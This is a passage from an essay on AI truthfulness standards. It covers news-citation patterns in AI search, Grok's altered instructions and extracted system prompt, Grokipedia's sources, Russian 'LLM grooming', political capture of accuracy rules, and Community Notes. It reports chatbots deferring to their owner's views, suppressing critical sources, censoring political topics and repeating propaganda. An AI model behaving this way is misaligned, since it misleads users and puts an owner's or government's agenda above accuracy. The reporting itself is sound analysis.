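At least one answer would therefore nearly always rely on a misleading source, though the reward model would select that answer only if it scored highest. The true figure would be lower because real attempts overlap. Even so, more searching does not protect against cherry-picking if the final choice depends on what convinces raters.

WebGPT also showed a cultural slant. When asked 64 times what a wedding looks like, it used the word "America" or "American" in 20 answers and focused on another named culture in only four. Each description could still have had a good reference. Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to find evidence for and against a claim, which would show raters some of what a single model leaves out.

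### Which outlets AI search systems cite

WebGPT's successors reach far more people, and researchers can measure which sources they choose by counting citations. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, in which people put their own questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, an AI search company. Of the roughly 366,000 citations in the answers, 9 per cent were to news outlets.

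| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the 20 most cited | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To outlets rated high-quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8 per cent of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2 per cent, followed by the Financial Times, Axios and Time. OpenAI had announced partnerships with all of these except Reuters, but Yang could study only the systems' output, so he could not tell what caused the pattern. Reuters and the Associated Press supply news to thousands of other outlets, so a system that cited more newspapers might still be repeating the same reports.

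The Gini index measures how unequally citations are spread among the cited outlets, from 0 if every outlet gets the same number to nearly 1 if one outlet gets almost all of them. Perplexity has a higher index than Google, although its top 20 outlets have a smaller share of its citations, because the index also rises when a system cites many outlets only once or twice. If a system cites ten outlets ten times each, its index is 0. If it then adds 90 outlets with one citation each, the index rises to about 0.43, even though the original ten now get only 53 per cent of the citations. The top-20 share is easier to interpret as a measure of how much power a few outlets have.

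A later audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), covered all kinds of websites and again found the highest concentration in ChatGPT. On the audit's own measure, ChatGPT scored 0.648, Gemini 0.595, Perplexity 0.563 and Microsoft's Copilot 0.492. ChatGPT also cited the most sources per answer, 14.7 on average, while the others cited between seven and nine. A system that cites many sources per answer may therefore still draw unevenly on the web.

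Yang calls the political pattern a pronounced liberal bias. Most citations went to centrist outlets, but all three companies' systems cited left-leaning outlets at least 19 times as often as right-leaning ones. Yang classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, which reflects an outlet's audience more than its accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the systems favouring outlets with high quality ratings, though those ratings may have the same bias.

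### Grok's instructions

Citations can become concentrated without anyone planning it, but people can also control a chatbot's sources more directly. In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal its standing instructions, which included one to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added that instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

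That May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started to publish Grok's instructions. By early July, these included directions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness, but later put the main blame on separate code that had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, which people could not have discovered from the published instructions.

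The programmer Simon Willison then asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. The record of its steps showed it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison found no instruction telling it to do this. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for what Musk or the company might have said. xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of either.

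An employee, stray code and the model's own tendencies each changed what Grok relied on. Outsiders noticed two of the problems because Grok behaved oddly in public, and found the other two by extracting its instructions or reading its search record. A subtler change, such as ranking one think tank above another, might have gone unnoticed.

### Grokipedia's sources

Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had accused of spreading propaganda. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, with Wikipedia's. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected to Wikipedia, but the two researchers did this study independently of it.

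Fifty-six per cent of the articles carry a notice that they adapt Wikipedia's text, and these differ little from the originals. Grok rewrote the others more heavily, including 93 per cent of the articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
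| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with good scores from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Grokipedia's articles are longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources, so each article has more chances to include a bad one. This exaggerates the difference in blacklisted sources but doesn't affect the other rows, which compare shares of all citations. We should also expect Wikipedia to do well on a blacklist its own editors wrote. The outside ratings are a fairer test, and Grokipedia did worse on those too, although neither set of ratings covers most of the sites the two encyclopedias cite.

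Some of Grokipedia's sources are hard to defend by any standard. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, whereas Wikipedia cited neither. These are a tiny fraction of its citations, but 21.7 per cent of its articles on controversial topics cited a blacklisted source. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta (2025) reports that the comparable figure for Wikipedia was 2 per cent in a preliminary version of the analysis.

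Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia leaned more on academic sources than Wikipedia, with 19 academic sites among its 100 most cited, compared with Wikipedia's two. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared matching articles and found that Grokipedia had the lower share of academic sources in 69 per cent of 1,000 heavily edited pairs. When the researchers repeated the test in September 2026 on 200 pairs about core topics, the figure was 88 per cent. Both results can be right because the 100 most-cited sites account for only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations and 30 per cent of Wikipedia's. The comparison of matching articles is the better guide for the subjects that readers and editors care about most.

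Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations between Grok and users of X. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, supports a claim with a conversation in which someone asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. The same family of models wrote both the claim and its source, so the citation is not independent evidence, even though it looks like it.

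Readers have few ways to object. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, found a false claim in her own entry that her team had censored 22 million tweets. She reported it through the site's suggestion box, and the correction took about two weeks. On Wikipedia, she could have presented her evidence on a public discussion page and appealed to human editors.

### The Pravda network

People outside an AI company can also influence which sources its software uses by publishing material for it to find. The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. The sites copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group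 that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM (large language model) grooming.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

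Their own test used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. In April 2025 they entered 13 prompts into each chatbot, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely matched stories that appeared only on Pravda sites.

Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the disinformation, and Gemini gave about two-thirds of those. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 per cent. Four of these cited the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

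Of the 34 answers with links, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts that matched Pravda stories, and none from the prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They therefore blame data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources.

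That argument shows that the network had not taken over chatbots' answers in general, but it doesn't rule out grooming on obscure subjects. A propagandist trying to influence a chatbot would do best to write about subjects nobody else has covered. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes both data voids and deliberate grooming as causes of chatbot errors. Riddle, which covers Russian affairs, argues that the later findings are compatible with the trend NewsGuard reported. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose.

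The lower figure is the better estimate for prompts like those in the study, because the researchers published their method and separated repeating a claim from debunking it. But the test was small. Its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so they provide much less evidence than answers to 416 different questions would, and none of the prompts came from ordinary users. Each chatbot also determined whether to search the web, according to the study's *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025), so the results can't show how much of the problem came from training text and how much from search. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since blocking a website from search is much quicker than retraining a model.

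Few people will ask about the invented details of a biological laboratory in Armenia, but those who do are likely to live nearby and have the most reason to care about the answer. Blocking the Pravda sites would help them only until the stories moved to new addresses. Reliable local reporting would help for longer, but it needs funding.

### A default source of facts

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, expects chatbots to take over much of the work of settling facts. He told a journalism conference that this could happen in about a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*). Chatbots now search, retrieve documents and run code as well as predict words, and he thinks their remaining errors are gradually being fixed. People might then come to trust them as they came to trust Wikipedia.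 He did not call this shift inevitable or good.

He expects people to take "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots, leaving journalists with contested questions and storytelling. But someone has to decide which questions are simple. Developers could disagree about whether Kosovo's status is a simple question, and most users would see only the resulting answer.

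Chatbots also depend on the reporters they might replace. In *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Narayanan called the imbalance of power between AI companies and publishers the "real crisis". Publishers need the audience that chatbots can bring, but an AI company can do without any single publisher, so it can pay less than the journalism is worth. If local newspapers closed as a result, chatbots could find only propaganda on more subjects. Narayanan wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies design their algorithms.

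Newspaper editors have always chosen what their readers learn, and few people object. But an editor's choices usually reach only one newspaper's readers, while an AI company can change the answers given to all its users with one line of instructions. Wikipedia is closer in scale to an AI company. Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply that its English edition had about seven billion page views in October 2025. But thousands of volunteers share control of Wikipedia, and no owner can rewrite its policy on sources overnight.

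Newspaper and encyclopedia editors also work in public. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, and a rival can point out what is missing from it. Wikipedia records all edits and most of the arguments behind them. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a critic has to ask many questions and compare the answers to discover that it rarely cites a particular outlet.

A dissatisfied reader can leave any of the three, and switching chatbots is often free, but it is hard to know when to switch. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which people compared two answers that both cited news. People tended to prefer longer answers, but Yang found no significant link between their choices and the quality or political leaning of the outlets. If that holds more widely, a company that chose worse sources would lose few customers over it.

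Defenders of AI search can point out that users are free to check the citations, which helps catch invented claims and misquotations but doesn't reveal omitted studies. The café owner could open every link in her answer, find that the chatbot described each study accurately, and still not know that a dozen others found no job losses. She would have to run her own search or ask a different system to find them.

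Users could often see different news outlets by asking another company's system. Yang compared how often each model cited each outlet, using a score on which 1 means identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. No single company controlled which outlets users saw, at least in 2025. But all three companies' systems rarely cited right-leaning outlets, so a user who compared them would still have missed much the same material.

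Competitors may also fill that gap by giving each political audience the sources it already trusts. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has a search engine built on Perplexity's technology. Perplexity's own models cited 1,430 news outlets in Yang's data, but when DiResta tried the Truth Social version, it relied almost entirely on Fox News, The Epoch Times, The Washington Times and Just the News. It still answered correctly that the 2020 election was not stolen. She attributes that answer to the articles it cited, in which Fox grudgingly acknowledged this. A system with so few sources can correct a user's false belief only if one of those outlets has already published the correction.

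## Political control of the standard and designs to prevent it

If one chatbot relies on poor sources, its users can switch to another. But if a government controls the accuracy standard, it can change the answers of every company under its authority at once, so users lose that option. Capture occurs when a group controls the standard and uses it for ends other than accuracy. A company or a lobby could also capture the standard, but a government can make it compulsory.

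### How capture could happen

Evans and colleagues describe one likely route to political control. On a politically charged subject, someone in power appoints sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that rules on AI statements. Their rulings favour the side that appointed them, and later judges follow those rulings as precedent. The body may also use AI evaluators that it previously judged truthful, and these repeat the bias, which can then outlast the people who introduced it.

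Suppose the body has issued 1,000 rulings on economic claims, 100 of them wrong in the government's favour, and has trained an AI evaluator on all of them. The government loses an election and honest judges take over. After they issue 250 sound rulings, the old ones still make up 80 per cent of the evaluator's training data. The new judges would have to find the 100 bad rulings without anything in the data to identify them.

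Political control of an adjudicator gives different powers from control of a certifier. An adjudicator rules on statements after someone challenges them, so whoever controls it can censor individual claims. A certifier examines systems before their release, so whoever controls it could approve only those trained to accept official beliefs, which Evans and colleagues call "brainwashed" systems.

Many powerful people would have a motive to control the standard. A governing party may want to hide a scandal, and tobacco companies in the 1950s would not have welcomed an AI system that linked smoking to cancer. Evans and colleagues point out that such statements from an AI system are more threatening when people know the system is truthful. Powerful people would therefore have more reason to capture a standard that works well.

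One reader worried about how a captured standard would affect the AI systems themselves. In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question session with Cotton-Barratt, Evans and their co-authors, the reader asked whether politicians and chief executives inspired by the paper might put more pressure on AI systems to believe false things or to lie about what they believe. The reader also asked how to weigh the downsides of people trusting AI more.

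Lies would be easier to detect than false beliefs, because researchers might one day build a lie detector that compares an AI system's statements with its beliefs. A system that believed a false official version would pass the test, as the antacid maker's assistant would. It might also rely on the falsehood when giving advice on other subjects.

One author replied that the danger was real, but doubted that a problem should be left unsolved for fear that people would become complacent about the solution. Another expected some regulation of AI falsehoods whatever the paper said. The reader largely accepted this, but doubted that regulation inspired by the paper would differ much from what would happen anyway.

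The point about complacency answers the worry about trust but does not show how to reduce the pressure to believe falsehoods. The prediction about regulation has more support, since China and the United States have both written rules on truth in AI.

### China's accuracy rule

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August, cover AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable, and to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. They must also uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content, including anything that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

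The measures do not specify what a provider should do when a true statement harms the nation's image. A cautious company would suppress the statement, because the political clause is a prohibition, while the accuracy clauses only require providers to improve accuracy.

The political requirements also apply to most of the steps that turn a written standard into an answer. Companies must write data-labelling rules that comply with the measures. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Inspectors can ask about training data and labelling rules, and regulators can suspend a service in serious cases.

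In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and generally asked each one in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example by failing to identify Gao Yu as a journalist who was arrested. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese.

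| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–3% | 6–10% (OpenAI's only) |

BaiChuan did not give more completely wrong answers than OpenAI's models, but it refused most of the questions. A rule against false statements would not penalise those refusals, so a government could censor heavily without breaking it. The rule would penalise the model that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

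Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from censored Chinese text. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers might also explain the refusals, but then the gap between Chinese and American models should have appeared on harmless questions too, and it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

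Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the measures took effect, but it also had academic origins. The regulator's reports are more direct evidence. After a campaign in 2025, it announced that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Together, this evidence makes it likely that the rules account for much of the gap. The reports also show that the regulator was still enforcing its policy two years after the measures began.

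Chinese censorship may also affect foreign models, because their developers train on Chinese text. Fortune (2026) describes a study of China's media, published in *Nature*, in which researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. The evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's models, but a government that controls what people publish can influence an AI system without giving its developer any instructions.

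### Truth-seeking in American rules

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

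The order's definition of truth-seeking is close to what most scientists would want. Its definition of neutrality is less even-handed, because the only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. An official could use the order against a model that exaggerates discrimination and overlook one that denies it. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

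The order has much less force than China's measures. It makes exceptions for national security systems, and it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. A company that ignores it can still sell to everyone except the government. But developers usually sell nearly the same model to governments and the public, and may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain two versions.

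The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In December 2025 the office issued a memo that requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents about each model and a way for users to report bad answers. The memo relies mainly on disclosure and leaves agencies to judge whether a model is truthful. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, so the principles should now apply to new federal purchases. No study like Pan and Xu's seems to have measured whether models' answers have changed as a result.

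Trump signed a second order in December 2025, aimed at state AI laws. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list burdensome ones, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs". He gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, the same deadline to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a state that resists could go to court.

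The order's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. It suggested that the law might force models to produce false results. That can happen if a state requires a system to misreport a fact. But many of the systems covered by such laws score job applicants or borrowers, and a score is not simply true or false. If a company trained its system on past hiring decisions, a low score may accurately predict that managers would reject an applicant but give little information about how well she would do the job. Officials who call that score a "truthful output" have already decided whether it should measure managers' decisions or job performance.

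### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC was by then in a dispute with NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots for Pravda network propaganda. NewsGuard bases its ratings on nine published criteria, and its customers include advertisers and AI developers. Anyone who changed its ratings could therefore change which sources some AI systems rely on.

The FTC began investigating NewsGuard in May 2025 with a 21-page demand for documents. Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* reports that the agency was also investigating 16 other groups, alleging a conspiracy to boycott conservative and independent media. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages, then sued in February 2026. According to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), the company accused the FTC of censoring it for its opinions about news sources,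 and the agency called the accusation "untethered from both law and fact".

NewsGuard's critics and defenders can each make a case about political bias in its ratings. NewsGuard gave the Trump-friendly network Newsmax 20 points out of 100, and Newsmax replied that one of NewsGuard's founders was a Democratic activist and donor. But Truthdig lists ratings that don't follow party lines, with Fox News at 69.5, ahead of the left-leaning MS NOW at 49.5, and the conservative *National Review* at 92.5, ahead of CNN at 80. These four scores make it unlikely that NewsGuard simply marks down conservatives, though they can't rule out bias across thousands of sites.

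NewsGuard also claims that the FTC held up a $13 billion merger between two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, until they agreed not to use NewsGuard's services. If so, the government reduced an evaluator's influence without disproving any of its ratings or appointing sympathetic judges, which is the route Evans and colleagues describe.

The FTC withdrew its demand on 17 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). The lawsuit continued, and on 6 October appeal judges in Washington asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, as Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

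In a parallel case in August 2025, a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding evidence of "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). Media Matters' president, Carusone, says in *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC later agreed never to issue the group a similar demand. Courts can evidently protect evaluators from a government, but NewsGuard negotiated for seven months before suing, and a smaller company might have changed its ratings to avoid the expense.

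### Dividing the work among several bodies

Evans and colleagues suggest that separate bodies could handle certification and adjudication, so that no single group controls both. The two bodies could also catch each other's mistakes. A certifier can test a system thoroughly but may not notice if the company later releases a different version, while an adjudicator sees only the statements that someone records and challenges. Other organisations could try to provoke released systems into making false statements, then publish the results.

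More bodies also give a captor more targets. Suppose there are five evaluators, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of capture:

chance that at least one is captured: 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

chance that at least three are captured: ≈ 6%

chance that all five are captured: 0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

Whether five evaluators are safer than one depends on how their verdicts combine. If a system needs only one approval, a dishonest developer can take it to a captured evaluator. If it needs all five, a single captured evaluator can block a truthful system. Majority rule keeps the risk of either to about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single evaluator.

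The calculation assumes that capturing one evaluator does not make capturing the others more likely. This assumption fails if one government can pressure all of them, as the FTC did when it investigated 17 groups. Evaluators in different countries, with different sources of income, would be more independent of each other.

Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised evaluation, modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. Such systems rely on many people who may live far apart and be hard to identify, so a government would struggle to replace or threaten them all. But anonymity also makes it harder to detect one person posing as many contributors.

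### Competing evaluators and a divided public

Another option is for a government agency to set minimum requirements and license competing private evaluators to enforce them. Evans and colleagues suggest this mainly as a way to avoid expensive regulation, but it could also make capture harder. If users could choose which evaluator their chatbot followed, they could leave one that had begun to repeat the government's views.

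Competition among evaluators may not reward accuracy. Developers who pay their evaluators will favour lenient ones, as banks did when they shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If users choose the evaluator, many will prefer one that agrees with them. Republicans and Democrats could then have separate certified versions of the facts, and certification would make each version more convincing.

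Defenders of competition can reply that this division already exists, since Truth Social's search engine and Grokipedia each offer an alternative set of sources. A single official standard might not reunite the public either, because people who distrust the government would reject its standard and look elsewhere. But even if the public would be divided under either approach, competition could still make the division worse.

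A better reply is to limit what evaluators can compete over. Evans and colleagues suggest more than one standard, with a strict one for systems that mostly avoid controversy and a looser one for systems that discuss disputed subjects with suitable caveats. Everyone could then share the strict standard on matters such as drug doses and election dates, and choose among evaluators for disputed subjects such as the minimum wage.

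The licensing agency could also test every evaluator on the same questions, chosen because their answers will soon be known, such as upcoming inflation figures or court rulings. An evaluator could be as conservative or progressive as its customers liked, but it would have to publish how often it had been wrong. Someone would still have to choose the questions, but controlling that choice would give less power than ruling on every statement, and outsiders could check the results.

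### Caveats and precedent

If capture happens anyway, a rule proposed by Evans and colleagues could limit the damage. It would allow AI systems to express almost any view with a suitable caveat. In their example, a system says that the official body would probably consider its next statement false, then makes the statement so that people can reassess it. They regard a ban on expressing an opinion even with caveats as a warning sign. China's measures impose such a ban on some political content. The American order does better, since it allows ideological judgements that users request or can easily see.

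A captured body could still misuse the rule by demanding caveats for true statements. If a system had to add "officials dispute this" whenever it reported a rise in unemployment, its report would be accurate, but readers might discount the figures. Defenders could ask the body to publish how often it requires caveats on each subject. That would help outsiders notice if the caveats clustered around facts that embarrassed the government.

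The second rule would weaken precedent. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to base their rulings on outside evidence instead of earlier rulings. Evaluators would also treat many rulings as provisional and keep reviewing them. The developer could present evidence, and the evaluators would publish as much of their reasoning as possible. In the earlier example, the honest judges could then reopen all 1,000 economic rulings without waiting for a challenge.

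Weak precedent helps whoever holds power, because a later government's appointees can overturn good rulings as quickly as honest judges can overturn bad ones. Requiring judges to cite new evidence or a specific mistake in the old reasoning would slow those appointees more than it would slow honest judges. The same requirement should apply to AI evaluators, whose developers would have to retrain them whenever a ruling changed so that they didn't keep applying the old precedent.

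### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, would place more of the responsibility on model providers. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be small, but they expect the damage to science, education and public debate to build up. They found that European Union law imposes only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth.

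"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a general duty on providers to reduce careless speech and calls for companies to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. As a precedent, it cites a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. No country seems to have adopted the proposal. The European Commission has since withdrawn the draft AI Liability Directive, one of the laws the paper examines.

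A duty of care could require fewer official rulings on what is true. A court could ask whether a company had tested its medical answers and corrected errors it knew about, without ruling on every sentence its chatbot produced. Judges are usually harder to replace than agency staff, and they have to hear both sides and give reasons. But they also tend to follow precedent, so a mistaken judgment about a scientific question might last longer than one by a more flexible body.

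The duty would protect people only where courts are independent. China's measures already include a legal duty to improve accuracy, but Pan and Xu's results suggest that such a duty helps little when the same government decides which truths are acceptable. In the United States, a court stopped the FTC's demand to Media Matters even though the president supported the agency's leadership.

### Community Notes

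All these designs rely on someone choosing trustworthy judges. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to avoid this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then fits a formula to all the ratings:

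predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The terms f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on the same scale of opinion. The software works out these positions from which people rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for opinion. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if i_n reaches 0.40.

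Suppose there are 900 raters in one camp, at position +1, and 100 in the other, at −1. All are equally generous, so i_u is 0, and μ is 0.4. The first camp's average rating is then 0.4 + i_n + f_n and the second's is 0.4 + i_n − f_n. Adding the two and rearranging gives

i_n = (first camp's average + second camp's average) / 2 − 0.4

The real software also penalises large values, which this example leaves out.

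| Note | First camp (900) | Second camp (100) | Average of all 1,000 | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the second camp's candidate | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |
| Corrects the date of a photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Yes |

The first note has the higher overall average, but the formula attributes most of its support to opinion. Even with perfect ratings from the first camp, a note would need an average of 0.6 from the second, and recruiting another 10,000 supporters in the first camp would not change that.

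Anyone trying to take control would therefore have to infiltrate the second camp. If its 100 real members gave a note an average rating of 0.2, raising the average to 0.6 would take 100 fake members who all rated the note helpful. The fake accounts would first have to rate other notes as the second camp does, or the software would not place them in that camp. This is harder than packing a panel with sympathetic judges, though a note with only a few ratings would be much easier to manipulate.

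The need for agreement also keeps most notes from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent never appeared on X. Many of these were presumably poor or unnecessary. But in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections for which volunteers had proposed notes, and found that users did not see an accurate note on 74 per cent of them.

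Notes are also slow to appear. The institute found that they took an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022, although a few very late notes could account for much of that average. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by about 46 per cent once a note appeared, but late notes did little because most people had already seen the post. People still rate the notes, but X has begun to let AI systems write them, which might save time.

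X's owner can also change the rules. In February 2025 Elon Musk claimed that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and said he would fix it. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders could at least rerun the formula and look for changes that favoured one side. Outsiders can't check an AI company's raters this way, because their judgements are private.

Adapting the system to chatbots would take some work, because a post on X may have millions of readers while a chatbot's answer usually has one. Volunteers could instead rate claims that recur in many answers, and developers could train their models on the results. This would guard against one party controlling the standard. But it would not have corrected the 1981 explanation of ulcers, which people of every political opinion accepted. As with equal approval, a camp that rejected the studies on vaccines and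 autism could also block an accurate note.

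## Whether a shared standard would keep errors from being corrected

Keeping politicians away from an accuracy standard does nothing about mistakes that everyone shares, such as the one about ulcers that Marshall and Warren's discovery eventually corrected. Evans and colleagues worry that a standard could unintentionally make such corrections rarer. They call this ossification, meaning that current beliefs harden and people become less likely to find and correct the errors in them.

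### Mill on infallibility

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes that they cannot be wrong. He considered the objection that governments already act on fallible judgement when they set taxes or go to war, so they may as well suppress errors too. He answered that we can rely on an opinion only because people have had every chance to refute it and have failed. If we stop them from trying, we lose our reason for relying on it.

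A standard for AI would leave people free to speak, so Marshall and Warren could have published under one. But Mill thought that silencing an opinion robbed those who disagreed with it even more than those who held it, because they never got to hear it. A doctor who gets her medical news from a chatbot could suffer a similar loss if the chatbot isn't allowed to mention a theory, although she could still find it in a journal.

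The size of that loss depends on how much of what people hear comes from AI. Evans and colleagues think AI could eventually produce most of the world's meaningful communication, in which case a rule that applied only to AI would still shape most of what people heard. They also think the core of the first standards might last for decades, like a constitution.

Mill also thought that people who never hear a true opinion challenged end up holding it as a "dead dogma", without understanding the reasons for it. He wanted them to hear objections from people who actually held them, or from a skilled devil's advocate if there were no real opponents. A language model can easily play devil's advocate.

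He thought that people would come to agree on more questions as knowledge grew, and that this was good as long as the agreed answers were true. A standard would therefore meet most of his concerns if it let an AI system state the consensus confidently and give the best case against it on request, but not if it prohibited the system from giving that case.

### How sharing evidence can spread a mistake

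Mill expected discussion to help people correct their errors. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes a situation in which sharing more evidence makes a group more likely to get stuck on the wrong answer.

Four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment she thinks is probably better. The group learns about the new treatment only when one of them uses it.

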